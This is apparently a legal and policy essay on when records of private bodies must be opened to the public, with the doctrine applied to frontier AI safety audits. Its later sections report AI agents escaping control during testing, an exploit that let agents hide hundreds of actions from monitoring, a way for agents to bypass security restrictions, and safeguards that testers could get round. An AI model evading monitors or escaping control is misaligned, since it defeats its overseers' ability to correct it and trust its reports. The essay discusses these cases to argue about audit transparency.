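On the other hand, if serving the public were enough to require disclosure, judges would have to decide which private documents people deserved to read. In the HSBC case, they would also have had to supervise prosecutors. Both appeals courts left the question of access to the Freedom of Information Act, which covers records held by federal agencies. The D.C. Circuit accepted that the AIG reports could stay private if an agency could properly withhold them under that act.

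The journalist Jason Leopold and his former employer, BuzzFeed, have tried that route for the thousand-page HSBC report (U.S. District Court for the District of Columbia, *Leopold v. DOJ*). They won a partial victory when the D.C. Circuit (2024) sent the case back for the trial judge to consider whether releasing any part of the report could cause foreseeable harm. In January 2026, eleven years after the monitor issued the report, the judge ruled that the Justice Department could withhold all of it. The judge thought even a redacted version might discourage foreign regulators from cooperating, according to Berg (2026), *BuzzFeed Loses Bid To Unseal HSBC Laundering Report*. Leopold and BuzzFeed appealed. The Bank Policy Institute, American Bankers Association and U.S. Chamber of Commerce filed a brief supporting the government before the appeals court had scheduled argument (*U.S. Chamber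 Coalition Amicus Brief*).

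## When records law reaches private bodies and private documents

The appeals courts left public access to the AIG and HSBC reports to the Freedom of Information Act (FOIA), a federal law. Every American state has its own counterpart. A private organisation can normally refuse a request under these laws. It may lose that protection if it works so much like a government agency that a court treats it as one, or if the law opens a particular document to the public regardless of who wrote it.

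### Four questions about a private body

A dispute over a school gave American state courts one of their main tests. Residents of Woodstock, Connecticut, wanted to see the finances of Woodstock Academy, a private corporation that the legislature had chartered in 1802. The town had no public high school, so it paid for its children to attend the academy, and three towns covered more than 95% of the running costs. The academy argued that its private legal form settled the matter. Adams (2020), in *FOIA Functional Equivalent Test*, describes how Connecticut's Supreme Court rejected that argument in 1980, using four questions from federal cases:

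- **Function:** does the body perform a governmental function?
- **Funding:** how much of its money comes from the government?
- **Control:** how closely does the government involve itself in the body's work?
- **Origin:** did the government create it?

A body that is enough like an agency on these four factors is its "functional equivalent" and must respond to records requests. Judges weigh the factors together, and none is essential. Courts in Maine, Nebraska, Ohio, Tennessee and Washington use the same four, although Tennessee's courts give the most weight to function.

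Judges can read the factors strictly, as they did for Envirotest, a company that tested vehicle emissions for Connecticut. The state paid it millions of dollars and kept offices at many of its testing stations, but a Connecticut appeals court ruled in 2000 that the company was not an agency. Envirotest did the work under a contract, and no statute required it to. The money was payment for services, and the officials at the stations evaluated the work but did not control it. According to Adams, the control factor requires "direct, pervasive, or continuous regulatory control". A law firm that advises a town on issuing bonds does not meet that standard merely because many laws regulate its profession.

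### A prison and a zoo

In 2007 Alex Friedmann, an editor at *Prison Legal News*, asked Corrections Corporation of America (CCA) for records of its operations in Tennessee, including what it had paid to settle lawsuits and whether officials had found that it broke its contracts. CCA refused. It had private founders and ran its own daily operations, and Tennessee's state and local governments supplied only 11.5% of its revenue.

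In *Alex Friedmann v. Corrections Corporation of America* (2009), the Tennessee Court of Appeals nevertheless treated CCA as a government agency. The judges were "at a loss" to see how running a state prison could be anything less than a governmental function. The state constitution requires Tennessee to provide prisons, and only a government can lawfully imprison people. The judges also thought the revenue figure was of little use, since government contracts probably supplied most of CCA's Tennessee revenue.

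Friedmann still did not get everything he wanted. A separate statute limited public access to records about inmates at the one prison that CCA ran directly for the state. The statute did not apply to the prisons CCA ran under contracts with local governments, so the public could ask for more records from those prisons, even though the state was less directly involved. The trial judge had yet to decide which of those prisons' documents were public records. CCA then withheld settlement agreements and reports from inmates' lawsuits, arguing that they were not public records, and the dispute returned to the Tennessee Court of Appeals.

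The zoo case began with elephants. Seattle ran Woodland Park Zoo until 2002, when it handed the management to a private non-profit society. Alyne Fortgang asked the society for records about the elephants and got keepers' notes, medical records and a budget, but the society refused most of her other requests. It argued that the records law could never apply to a private body. In the Washington Supreme Court's *Fortgang v. Woodland Park Zoo* (2017), the judges disagreed and adopted the four-factor test, but Fortgang lost under it:

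- No law obliges a city to run a zoo, so the society did not perform a governmental function.
- The funding evidence was inconclusive. At most about 30% of the zoo's money was public, but some of it was a fixed share of a tax, which is more like an agency's budget than a contractor's fee.
- The city appointed three of the society's 38 board members and could audit its use of public money. The society, however, set prices, hired staff and managed the animals.
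- Private citizens had founded the society.

On control, the judges distinguished between the day-to-day running of an organisation and its regulation. They saw no good reason to give the public more access to an organisation's records just because its field was heavily regulated.

The judges understood the test as a way to stop governments from working in secret through private surrogates. In an earlier Washington case, the city of Marysville had directed a consulting firm's work expressly to avoid the records law, whereas Seattle had given up much of its control over the zoo. That distinction makes sense if the aim is to catch evasion, but it also means that the more completely a government withdraws from a service, the weaker the public's claim to the records becomes. This is awkward because the government then knows less about the service and has fewer records of its own to release.

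### When the factors split evenly

Steven Horvath lives in Seattle's Metropolitan Improvement District, nearly 300 blocks of downtown where property owners pay the city a special charge for extra cleaning, security and marketing. The city hires a private non-profit, DBIA Services, to run the programme. Horvath received many of the records he asked for, but not those showing staff pay.

In *Horvath v. DBIA Servs* (2025), the Washington Supreme Court majority found that two factors favoured applying the records law to DBIA and two did not. Public safety and sanitation were core governmental functions, and about 93% of DBIA's money came from charges that the city council had imposed. But the city did not manage DBIA's daily operations, and a private association had created it. Because the factors were evenly split, the majority considered the purpose of the test. Horvath had to pay for DBIA's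 operations and salaries, so exempting DBIA from the records law would frustrate government transparency. DBIA also often presented itself as the district, which the city had created.

Justice Madsen disagreed. She pointed out that DBIA's guards and street staff could not enforce the law, and that the police patrols it funded remained under police command. She argued that, on the majority's reasoning, a shop that paid someone to pick up litter outside would be a government agency. This seems exaggerated, because the shop would have no public funding and function is only one of the factors. Her objection to the tie-break is stronger, because private bodies will find it hard to predict whether the law covers them if judges can add the value of transparency after weighing the factors.

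An even split had the opposite result in Ohio that year. Michael Newman wanted records from the Greater Columbus Arts Council, a non-profit that distributes the city's arts grants. In *Newman v. Greater Columbus Arts Council*, Marti (2025), a special master who advises Ohio's Court of Claims, found that the council performed a governmental function and got more than 98% of its funding from public offices. But there was no evidence that the government had created the council, and Newman had not shown enough government involvement or regulation, so Marti recommended against treating it as a public office. Ohio judges presume that a private body is not a public office, and the requester needs clear and convincing evidence to overcome that presumption.

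Marti recommended giving Newman some records under a separate Ohio statute, which opens the contracts and related financial records of non-profits that provide services to government. Newman could then see the invoices for a feasibility study of a film studio, but not the study itself.

Requesters elsewhere face similar uncertainty. Capeloto's *Transparency on Trial* describes a review by the lawyer Craig Feiser, who found that courts in 34 states had considered access to records of privatised services by early 1999. He called the approach flexible in 22 states and restrictive in 12. Restrictive courts usually ask a single question, such as whether a public body has the record. Capeloto updated the review in 2013 and found new decisions in 21 of the 34 states. In 13 of those states, the new decisions seemed to depart from earlier rulings.

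### Which functions count as governmental

Much of the disagreement concerns the function factor. In November 1996, two convicted sex offenders escaped from a prison near Houston. Texas officials had not known the men were in the state, because they had come from Oregon and were serving their sentences in a private prison. *Privatized Government Functions and Freedom of Information* (Bunker and Davis, 1998) used the escape to argue that records law had not kept up with privatisation.

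Bunker and Davis were particularly critical of Florida. Its legislature had extended the records law in 1975 to any private business "acting on behalf of any public agency". The state's Supreme Court then told judges to weigh a list of factors when deciding whether a business was doing so. In the same case, it held that the law did not cover architects whom a school board had hired to oversee school construction, largely because the board had not given them any power to make decisions. Bunker and Davis feared that, because judges had so many factors to weigh, officials could draft contracts to keep records private.

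One proposal is for judges to treat certain privatised activities as "public functions" regardless of the provider's legal form. The idea comes from constitutional law. The Bill of Rights generally restricts only governments, but in *Marsh v. Alabama* (1946) the Supreme Court applied the First Amendment in a town that a private company owned. Under the proposal, similar reasoning would allow a company that takes over a government service to be made to open its records.

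Judge Patricia Cottrell of the Tennessee Court of Appeals warned in *Kimberly Kay Allen v. John Day* (2006) of a "troubling potential for overexpansion" in the functional-equivalence test. She would start with what governments have traditionally done, such as policing, imprisoning people, deciding legal disputes and educating children. She did not count managing a sports arena or cleaning government offices among these functions. She still agreed with her colleagues that the arena's private manager had to disclose records, because a Tennessee statute made operating such an arena a governmental function.

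The two positions are closer than they seem. Bunker and Davis were writing about services that governments had handed over, and they excluded companies that perform only narrow duties for an agency. Neither approach clearly covers a private body whose work is important to the public but has never been a government's job. Cottrell's agreement in the arena case suggests that a legislature can solve this problem by declaring the work a governmental function, so that judges don't have to look for a tradition of governments doing it.

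An official designation can have a similar effect. The Tennessee Secondary School Athletic Association is a private non-profit that makes and enforces rules for school sports. In 1972 the state's Board of Education named it the organisation to regulate them, though later wording was weaker. In 2011 the association investigated whether a private school had given athletes improper financial aid, and obtained the school's internal report. A Nashville newspaper asked for the records.

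In *City Press Communications, LLC et al. v. Tennessee Secondary School Athletic Association* (2014), the Tennessee Court of Appeals ruled for the newspaper. The judges reasoned that education was a governmental function and that the board had regarded regulating school sports as part of its job. Public employees held 17 of the 18 seats on the association's governing bodies. The association had to produce the records with students' names redacted. The case shows that records law can open a private body's investigative file on a private institution, though here the investigator was also the regulator.

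Requesters have had less success getting records from bodies that only contribute to someone else's decision. Madsen cited a Washington non-profit that interviewed child victims for the police and prosecutors under a county contract. Prosecutors used the interviews in criminal cases, but an appeals court held that the non-profit did not perform a governmental function, because it did not control investigations or charges. Florida's architects fell outside the records law for much the same reason. In *Thomas M. Gautreaux v. Internal Medicine Education Foundation, Inc* (2011), the Tennessee Supreme Court similarly denied access to the records of a non-profit whose members had to be on a state university's faculty. The Tennessee Court of Appeals later explained that the university controlled only routine administrative tasks.

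### A private study behind a public rule

A requester can also base the argument on the document rather than on the status of its author. In one version, which Capeloto calls the "nature of records" approach, judges ask whether the contents are public information, regardless of who holds the document. Pennsylvania moved towards this approach in 2008, when its legislature extended the records law to documents that directly relate to a governmental function, even if a third party holds them. A court there later ordered a state university's private foundation to disclose fundraising records.

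Federal law is less generous. In *Forsham v. Harris* (1980), a group of doctors failed to get the raw data from a federally funded diabetes study through FOIA. Private researchers in the University Group Diabetes Program had used about $15 million in federal grants to follow more than 1,000 patients for several years and compare treatments. They reported that patients taking tolbutamide, a common diabetes drug, were more likely to die of heart disease, and the Food and Drug Administration (FDA) relied on the study when it proposed warning labels. The doctors doubted the findings and requested the data from the government after the researchers refused to share it.

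The Supreme Court ruled against them by seven votes to two, for three reasons:

1. The researchers were not a federal agency. The government paid for the study and had some oversight, but it did not supervise the work from day to day.
2. The data were not agency records, because no agency had created or obtained them. Under the terms of the grant, the government could have demanded the data, but it had not done so, and FOIA does not oblige an agency to acquire documents for a requester.
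3. The FDA's reliance on the study made no difference. Using the researchers' conclusions did not turn data that the agency had never obtained into agency records.

Justice William Brennan, who dissented with Justice Thurgood Marshall, objected that the public could not properly examine a government decision without the evidence behind it. He would have looked at how closely the government was involved with the data and how much the data mattered to its decision. The majority's rule is much easier to apply, because an official only has to check whether the agency created or obtained the document. But it gives an agency a reason to rely on a summary and leave the evidence with the summary's author.

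Congress changed the rule for some research in 1998, after a dispute over Harvard air-pollution data behind new federal limits on fine particles. Senator Richard Shelby added a provision to a spending law that told the White House budget office to make data from federally funded research available through FOIA. The budget office interpreted this narrowly in 1999. Under its rule, a requester can ask the agency for the data, and the agency then has to get them from the researchers, if:

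- a federal grant or similar award to a university, hospital or other non-profit paid for the research;
- the data relate to published findings; and
- the government used those findings to develop an action with the force of law, such as a regulation.

The rule excludes drafts, peer reviews, trade secrets and private medical information. Supporters of the Shelby Amendment wanted businesses to be able to check the science behind the regulations they had to follow. Many scientists feared that businesses would use the amendment to harass researchers and that patients would be less willing to take part in studies.

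The amendment might well have given the doctors in *Forsham* the data they wanted, with patients' details removed, if the FDA had made its warnings binding. It would not have helped them if a drug company had paid for the study, because the public can now get the data a regulator relied on only when public money paid for them.

### European tests of effect and need

The European Union's access regulation covers documents that EU institutions hold, whether they wrote or received them. A company therefore cannot keep one of these documents secret merely because the company wrote it. Disputes are instead about whether an exception applies, especially the one for commercial interests.

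The Court of Justice of the European Union applied that exception to privately written rules in *Public.Resource.Org and Right to Know v Commission* (C-588/21 P, 2024). Two non-profits that campaign for free access to the law had asked the European Commission for four technical standards, three on toy safety and one on nickel testing. The European Committee for Standardization, a private association, had adopted the standards, and its national members sell copies. The Commission refused, arguing that free access would damage those sales, and a lower EU court agreed.

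The Court of Justice overruled them both. It concluded that the standards were part of EU law and that people must be able to find out what the law requires, so there was an overriding public interest in disclosure, even if the standards bodies lost money. The court based this on the standards' legal role. The Commission requests such standards to support EU legislation and publishes references to them in the EU's official journal, and a product that follows one is presumed to meet the corresponding legal requirements. Using the standards is usually voluntary, but proving compliance another way can be difficult and expensive. The court did not decide whether copyright protects the standards.

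*PTC Therapeutics International v European Medicines Agency* (C-175/18 P, 2020) concerned evidence that a company had to submit to a regulator. PTC had given the agency a clinical study report to get permission to market Translarna, its treatment for Duchenne muscular dystrophy. When another drug company asked for the report, the agency decided to release it after redacting some details, including information that might identify patients. PTC sued to keep the whole report confidential, arguing that competitors could use it to win approval for their own products.

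The Court of Justice sided with the agency. It held that an EU body may, but need not, presume that a whole category of documents is confidential. The court's adviser, Advocate General Gerard Hogan, had recommended such a presumption for clinical study reports. If the body examines a document individually, a company that objects must identify the passages whose release would harm it and explain how. The risk must be reasonably foreseeable, and a general fear of competitors is not enough. The ruling puts much of the work on the company, which usually knows best which details are commercially valuable. However, the law covers only reports that the regulator holds, so it would not have applied if PTC had kept its report to itself.

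The European Court of Human Rights, a separate court that hears complaints against the countries in the Council of Europe, asks why the requester needs the information. In *Magyar Helsinki Bizottság v. Hungary* (2016), a human-rights group was studying how police appointed defence lawyers for suspects who had none. It suspected that police kept choosing the same lawyers and that depending on this work made those lawyers less effective. Two police departments refused to give the group the lawyers' names and the number of times they had appointed each one. Hungary's courts treated the names as personal data.

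The court ruled for the group by 15 votes to 2. It held that the right to free expression does not include a general right to see a government's information. Refusing a request can still violate that right when someone needs the information in order to speak on a public matter. The court set out four criteria for deciding when this is so:

1. **Purpose:** the requester needs the information for journalism or another contribution to public debate.
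2. **Nature:** the information is of public interest, for example because it reveals how officials conduct public affairs.
3. **Role:** the requester acts as a public watchdog. Journalists and campaign groups can qualify, as can academics, authors and popular bloggers.
4. **Availability:** the information already exists, so the authority would not have to gather it.

The group met all four. The government could still have justified its refusal by showing that it was lawful and necessary to protect an interest such as privacy, but the judges thought the lawyers had little privacy at stake in their professional appointments.

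In American records law, the requester's identity and motives usually do not matter. The Hungarian test, by contrast, gives a journalist or researcher a stronger claim than a curious neighbour or a commercial rival. This may make disclosure easier to defend, but it also lets officials argue about who deserves to ask. Like the EU's access regulation, the test concerns information held by a public authority, so it does not by itself give anyone a right to a private company's files.

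| Test | What it asks | What triggers access | What defeats it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Functional equivalence (many US states) | Does a private body work like a government agency? | A governmental function, public funding, day-to-day government control or government origin, weighed together | An ordinary service contract; mere regulation; in Ohio, a presumption that the body is private |
| Public-function proposal (Bunker and Davis) | Has a private body taken over a public function? | The nature of the work, whatever the provider's legal form | Narrow duties for an agency; work that was never a government's job |
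| Nature of records (some US states) | Is the content of the document public information? | A direct link to a governmental function, even if a third party has the document | Content about the body's private business |
| FOIA after *Forsham* | Is the document an agency record? | A federal agency created or obtained it | The agency relied on the document's conclusions but never obtained it; an exemption, such as the one for confidential commercial information |
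| Shelby Amendment | Did federally funded research support a government action? | A federal award to a non-profit, published findings, and use in an action with the force of law | Private funding; trade secrets; medical privacy |
| *Public.Resource.Org* (EU) | Does a privately written document have legal effects? | An EU institution has it, and it forms part of EU law | No legal effect, if commercial harm then outweighs the public interest |
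| *PTC Therapeutics* (EU) | Would disclosure harm the company in a specific way? | An EU body has the document, and the company has shown no specific harm | A foreseeable risk from particular passages; a justified presumption that covers the whole category |
| *Magyar Helsinki Bizottság* (Council of Europe) | Does the requester need the information to contribute to public debate? | A public authority has it, and the request meets the four criteria | Information the authority would have to gather; a refusal that is lawful and necessary, for example to protect privacy |

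## Applying the tests to frontier AI audits

Courts developed these tests in cases about murder hearings, prisons, a zoo and a diabetes study. This section applies them to frontier AI audits by analogy, so its conclusions are not settled law, and a judge could weigh the same facts differently.

Four of the five audits in the table have real examples. METR works inside Anthropic under contract, Illinois will require annual audits from 2028, CAISI tests models before release for the US government, and METR and Redwood Research investigated the attack on Hugging Face. The fifth is a hypothetical audit whose report is filed as evidence in California's lawsuit against OpenAI.

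| Factor | Voluntary embedded assessment | Annual audit required by statute | Government pre-release test | Investigation after an incident | Report filed in a lawsuit |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Who acts on the finding | The company | The company; the attorney general can sue | The company, and sometimes officials | The company | A judge |
| Tradition of openness | None; the practice is too new | None yet | Short and mixed | None settled | Long, for documents that matter to a ruling |
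| Governmental function | Unlikely; the company invites the auditor | Arguable; the law demands the work but a private firm does it | Yes | Unlikely, unless officials order it | No need to show one |
| Public money | None | None; the developer pays | Yes | None | Irrelevant |
| Government control of daily work | None | None; the state only regulates | Yes | None | Irrelevant |
| Government origin | None | The state created the duty, not the auditor | Yes | None | Irrelevant |
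| Who has the report | Company and auditor | Company and auditor; the state can get a redacted copy | A government agency | Company and auditor, unless officials obtain it | The court |
| Likely result under US tests | Closed | Closed, but the statute itself orders publication of a redacted version | Open to requests, with exemptions | Closed | Presumptively open, though a judge can seal parts |

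### Why a voluntary audit would probably stay private

Anthropic is developing three tiers of access for outside evaluators, according to Channel NewsAsia's *Anthropic grants outside evaluator METR employee-level access in AI safety push* (2026). Evaluators in the first tier carry out narrow investigations and need Anthropic's approval to publish. Those in the second tier see more and can publish without approval, subject to redactions they can challenge in public. METR is in the third tier. It has employee-like access and publishing rights similar to the second tier's, but cannot see customer data, legally privileged information or the design of the models.

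These rights come from the contract, and an outsider would struggle to find a law that adds to them. The First Amendment right of access applies to government proceedings, and no official takes part in METR's work at Anthropic. Even if a judge overlooked this, a tradition of public access would be hard to show, because embedded assessment of AI developers had barely begun before 2026. Anthropic compares it to the older practice of bank examination, but that would not help the outsider, since examiners' reports are generally confidential.

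The four factors for private bodies also favour secrecy. Donations fund METR. Its *Featured Research* page acknowledges that developers also give it free access and computing, but these are not public money. The government did not found METR and does not manage its work.

A requester's best argument would be that METR performs a governmental function, since protecting people from cyberattacks and biological weapons is a core job of government and METR has arguably taken on part of it. But Judge Cottrell's examples of governmental functions were policing, prisons, courts and schools, and inspecting a company's software at the company's invitation does not much resemble any of them. METR also only informs Anthropic's decision. The Washington non-profit that interviewed child victims for prosecutors kept its records private for a similar reason.

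The requester could also argue that the four-factor test is meant to stop governments from working in secret through private surrogates. ETV Bharat's *Anthropic Is Rapidly Accelerating AI Development Amid Slowdown Calls* (2026) reports that the Trump administration has encouraged AI companies to police themselves. But the administration does not direct the auditors the way Marysville directed its consultants. Its position is closer to Seattle's after the city handed over the zoo, so a hands-off federal policy probably weakens the public's claim to auditors' records.

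Public funding, which Anthropic has suggested for the long term, could change the outcome. If a federal grant paid for a non-profit's audit, and an agency then used the published findings in a binding rule, the Shelby Amendment could give the public access to much of the underlying data, though not trade secrets. The choice of who pays auditors, usually discussed as a question of independence, could therefore also affect who can read the evidence.

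### When the government relies on an audit or requires one

A private audit becomes more like public business once an official acts on it. Suppose METR had advised the Commerce Department in June on whether to let Fable 5 back on the market. People could hardly judge the department's decision without knowing the advice. But under *Forsham*, the department's reliance on the advice would not be enough to make it an agency record. Anyone could have requested METR's report, subject to the exemptions, if METR had emailed it to the department, but there would probably have been no agency record to request if officials had read it on Anthropic's premises and kept no copy.

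This problem rarely arises with a government institute, which writes its own report. FOIA covers CAISI's records, although the agency can withhold confidential commercial information.

Government institutes have also published results voluntarily. In November 2024, CAISI's predecessor and its UK counterpart released findings from their first joint pre-release test, on an updated version of Claude 3.5 Sonnet. The testers got the model to give "answers that should have been prevented", according to FedScoop's *Anthropic model subject of first joint evaluation*. The UK institute later published a survey of two years of testing, which found that the safeguards of every system it had tested could still be bypassed, according to the Department for Science, Innovation & Technology's *Inaugural report pioneered by AI Security Institute gives clearest picture yet*.

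In August 2026, by contrast, American officials decided not to publish their framework for reviewing models' hacking abilities. A requester could challenge that decision in court, but has no equivalent way to challenge Anthropic. Even in court, classified material would be very hard to get.

The argument about function is stronger when a statute requires the audit, because the legislature has decided that the public needs the work done. Connecticut's emissions tester avoided the records law partly because no statute required it to do the testing. The Illinois act only partly fills that gap, because it requires developers to hire an auditor but does not appoint one, and the state neither pays for the work nor manages it. A decree similarly forced AIG to hire its consultant, and his reports stayed private. An Illinois auditor's files would therefore probably stay closed under the general tests,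 but the public will get the redacted report because the act orders developers to publish it.

Legislators could go further and declare frontier AI auditing a governmental function, as Tennessee did with operating certain sports arenas. The FRONTIER Act, a federal bill, would take a step in that direction by licensing some auditors. Brundage and colleagues propose an "auditor of auditors", a non-profit that could revoke an auditor's accreditation. The government would have final approval of the non-profit's standards. Neither plan would necessarily give the public access to auditors' files, because judges distinguish regulating an organization from controlling its daily work, and the FRONTIER Act has its own FOIA exemption.

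### From an investigation to a court record

In November, California Attorney General Rob Bonta sued OpenAI in San Francisco over the Hugging Face attack, alleging that the company had created a public nuisance and broken the state's Unfair Competition Law. OpenAI replied that the suit singled it out over a problem every major AI lab had identified, according to CBS News' *California AG sues OpenAI over Hugging Face hack*.

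The California Attorney General's *Complaint for Abatement, Injunction, Civil Penalties, and Other Equitable Relief* alleges that OpenAI admitted losing control of its agents more than 80 times during testing, but refused to give details of all the incidents. It also alleges that OpenAI answered subpoenas with public information, blog posts and redacted copies of a few dozen communications. If that is accurate, even an official with the power to demand documents may struggle to get unredacted findings. The public might not get the attorney general's copy, because records laws commonly protect investigators' files.

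The public's claim to the full investigation report would be strongest if someone filed it in court. If the judge used it in deciding whether to order changes at OpenAI, the public would presumably have a right to read it under the federal cases, and OpenAI would have to justify sealing any part. The suit is in a state court with its own rules on sealing, so the federal cases are only a guide.

A report that the two sides merely exchange while preparing for trial would probably not qualify. If OpenAI instead settled and agreed to hire a monitor, AIG's and HSBC's experience suggests that the monitor's reports would stay private unless the settlement gave the court a role.

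Filing the report would not change its text. Under existing law, however, people's right to read it depends largely on who has held it, which has little to do with how much they need to read it.

### Four questions for policymakers

Judges can order disclosure only within the limits of these tests. A legislature does not have the same limits, and a developer can publish voluntarily. Both can still use the judges' reasons, most of which carry over to AI audits as four questions:

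1. Does the finding affect a release decision? Courts open documents that help a judge decide a case. An audit that helps a company decide whether to release a system has a stronger claim than one that sits in a drawer.
2. Do outsiders bear the risk? The court that opened DBIA's records gave weight to the fact that Steven Horvath had to pay for its work. People whom a system could harm without their agreement have at least as much at stake.
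3. Do outsiders rely on the result? Justice Brennan wanted the diabetes data open partly because of how much they mattered to a government decision. Investors, customers and lawmakers may also act on an auditor's conclusion.
4. Can outsiders learn it another way? HSBC's settlement left the public with no trial to attend, only a report it could not read. Secrecy does less harm when people can run the test themselves.

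If nobody outside the company bears the risk, the case for publishing the audit is weak. If people can get the same information elsewhere, publication is useful but less urgent. If the answers to the first three questions are yes and the answer to the fourth is no, keeping the audit secret should require a strong justification.

### METR's audit of Anthropic's research speed

On 5 November METR published an assessment of how much AI was speeding up Anthropic's AI research. The audit was voluntary, and Anthropic says it was separate from the embedded assessments the company pledged in September. METR studied data on training, computing power and unreleased models from 12 August to 29 October, and interviewed staff, according to Infobae's *Anthropic no ha puesto freno a la IA* (2026). It concluded that Anthropic was improving its models on well-defined tasks about twice as fast as between March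 2024 and October 2025, though the figure could be anywhere from 1.3 to 3 times. METR attributed about 80% of the acceleration to the use of AI, but called that estimate very uncertain too.

The finding bears on release decisions because Anthropic's safety policy includes thresholds for how much AI accelerates research. METR's companion piece, *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026), agreed with the company that catastrophic risk from its models as of 15 July was low. But METR thought it plausible that those models had already crossed Anthropic's early warning threshold. Ajeya Cotra, a METR researcher, went further and read the policy's "dramatic acceleration" threshold as already crossed, in a comment quoted in Zvi's *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027* (RSI is recursive self-improvement, or AI systems building better AI systems).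 Sam McCandlish, the Anthropic co-founder responsible for the policy, promised new safety and security measures and an analysis of where the company stood against the policy. It is unclear whether the audit changed any release, so the answer to the first question is a qualified yes.

Outsiders bear the risk. McCandlish wrote that the rate of acceleration "determines how quickly the risks from advanced models increase". Hugging Face's customers had no say in the OpenAI test that led to the attack, nor would they have any in how fast Anthropic builds its next model.

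They also have reason to rely on the result. Anthropic was planning to sell shares to the public later in November, in what could be the largest stock offering ever, according to NDTV's *Anthropic Rapidly Accelerating AI Development Amid Slowdown Calls*. Prospective shareholders would want to know how quickly the company's products were improving and whether it might have to slow down. McCandlish presented the report as giving the public "an independent, external view", and a company that describes an audit that way invites people to depend on it.

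Outsiders could learn some of this without METR. Anthropic's system card for Opus 5.5 had estimated an acceleration of at least 1.5 times, and the card for Haiku 5.5 estimated 1.7. METR's figure on Anthropic's index of test results was higher, at 1.9, because METR included models the company had not released. As Zvi points out, someone looking only at public models could argue that, apart from one jump with Mythos, progress had not sped up.

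Anthropic's public statements were also more confident than its private ones. In the public version of its August risk report, the company said AI was speeding up its research "but not yet by a factor of 2". *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted* (Brinsa, 2026) reports that the private version gave a central estimate just under two and said the true figure could plausibly be higher. The two versions do not strictly contradict each other, but a reader of the public one would have had little idea how close the estimate was to two.

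Claims about a model that is already on sale are easier to check. In May, METR (2026) reviewed Anthropic's February risk report and found that the report's evidence did not support its conclusion. For example, Anthropic had counted a missing survey answer as a no. METR still agreed that the risk from Opus 4.6 automating research was very low, partly because its own tests and the lack of public reports of such automation supported this. Outsiders could look for similar evidence about Opus 4.6, but not about the unreleased models behind the November finding.

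Together, the answers make a strong case for publishing METR's conclusions, as Anthropic allowed, but they do not settle how much of the evidence to publish with them. METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) discloses in its opening note that Anthropic redacted most of the evidence METR had found most informative. METR listed what it could and could not discuss, but some redactions were hard to describe without revealing the redacted information.

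Cotra (2026), in *Evidence about risk should be transparent*, had argued in September that readers should have to trust evaluators not to lie, but shouldn't have to trust their judgment. She wrote that published evidence would let other scientists reach their own view and make it harder for companies to get away with hiring friendly evaluators. She also wanted rival developers to learn from one another's safety work. McCandlish accepted that the redactions made METR's work harder to check, but said that revealing what was driving the speed-up would give others "a roadmap" for going faster.

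These positions conflict less than they seem to. A rival that learns to monitor its agents better probably makes everyone safer, while one that learns to double its research speed may increase the danger. McCandlish's argument is weaker when applied to the redactions that, according to NDTV, limited how METR could communicate more detailed estimates of the acceleration. Competitors would learn much less from a more exact figure than from an account of what caused the acceleration, though the figure might reveal something about unreleased models.

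### Whether a public function has any limit

Almost any product test could seem to satisfy the four questions. A carmaker tests the brakes before deciding to sell a car. Pedestrians bear some of the risk, drivers rely on the brakes, and neither group can read the test. If that were enough to require publication, manufacturers would have to publish all their product tests, and the idea of a public function would have no limit. Judge Cottrell already feared expanding the idea too far in cases about services that governments had handed to private bodies, and commercial product tests are much further from government than those services are.

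The fourth question excludes some of these tests because outsiders can run them. A consumer group can buy a car and crash it, but it cannot buy an unreleased AI model or a developer's internal monitoring system. The third question excludes many more, since engineers run most tests for one another and nobody outside the company relies on the results. The case for publication is strongest when an outside auditor's work is meant to give outsiders assurance, and weakest when it is advice to engineers.

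One audit can contain both advice for the developer and information that outsiders need. In the summer pilot at OpenAI, METR and Redwood found an exploit that agents could have used to hide hundreds of their actions from monitoring, The Straits Times reported. They also found a possible way for agents running in Codex, OpenAI's coding tool, to get around security restrictions and act with their users' full permissions. The technical details were advice, and publishing them before a fix would have helped attackers. Outsiders mainly needed to know that the monitoring had serious gaps and whether OpenAI had closed them. The public report should therefore include both OpenAI's statement that it had patched every vulnerability affecting its production safeguards and METR and Redwood's statement that they had not verified the fixes.

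A company could abuse this distinction by calling everything advice. According to Zvi's *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators*, OpenAI's own researchers will use Goodfire's work to make safety improvements, which makes it look like advice. But ITPro reported that OpenAI also counted the work among the independent assessments that it said supported its White House commitments, and for that purpose OpenAI was using it as assurance.

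Anthropic's tiers do not follow the distinction either. SecureBio is reviewing a chapter of the company's risk report. This sounds like assurance, but SecureBio is in the tier that needs approval to publish. Anthropic said it would consider expanding SecureBio's rights after the review.

Under one possible rule, a company could cite an outside assessment to reassure the public only if the assessor could publish its conclusions. Before the work began, the company would have to choose which assessments it might cite, so that it could not commission ten and cite only the best. It could still get private advice. But if that advice revealed an urgent danger to other people, calling it private should not justify keeping the danger secret, just as Delaware could not close a trial to the public by calling it arbitration.

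The boundary would still be rough. Safety certificates for lifts or aircraft parts might also pass the four questions, and perhaps some of them should be public. A legislature can deal with this more easily than a judge because it can choose a cutoff. Illinois based its cutoff on revenue and the computing power used in training, which excludes products such as toasters without the need to define a public function.

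### Whether a private company's decision is public business

Under current American law, a voluntary audit fails the tests mainly because a company deciding whether to sell a product is not governing anyone. Citizens have a claim to see how courts and agencies work because officials act in their name and can force them to obey. Anthropic cannot imprison anyone, its customers can leave, and the U.S. Constitution protects it from some kinds of compelled speech.

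The fact that AI companies are not governments is a weaker reason for legislators to leave audits private. California's climate law requires large companies to report their greenhouse-gas emissions without treating them as governments. The freedom to stop using a company's products also protects only its customers, and Hugging Face could not have avoided the attack by giving up ChatGPT.

When officials leave oversight to companies and their auditors, an audit may be the only outside check on a system. Judges treat the government's absence as a reason to keep a private body's records closed, but for a legislature it is a reason to require more publication. The judges' objection still limits how much publication to require. It would be a strong argument against opening a developer's board meetings or emails, but a weaker one against publishing the conclusions of an audit that the developer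 presents to the public as a safeguard.

### Whether a duty to publish would discourage audits

Companies could respond to a duty to publish by inviting fewer auditors. This objection is the hardest to answer because a developer can refuse a voluntary audit, leaving no findings to publish. Anthropic's *An update on independent evaluators* (2026) presents outside evaluation as a way to be publicly accountable without releasing information useful to malicious actors or commercially sensitive. If auditors had to publish everything they saw, Anthropic would have much less reason to let them in. Lawsuits like California's add to the problem, since a company may worry that a frank report will later be used as evidence against it.

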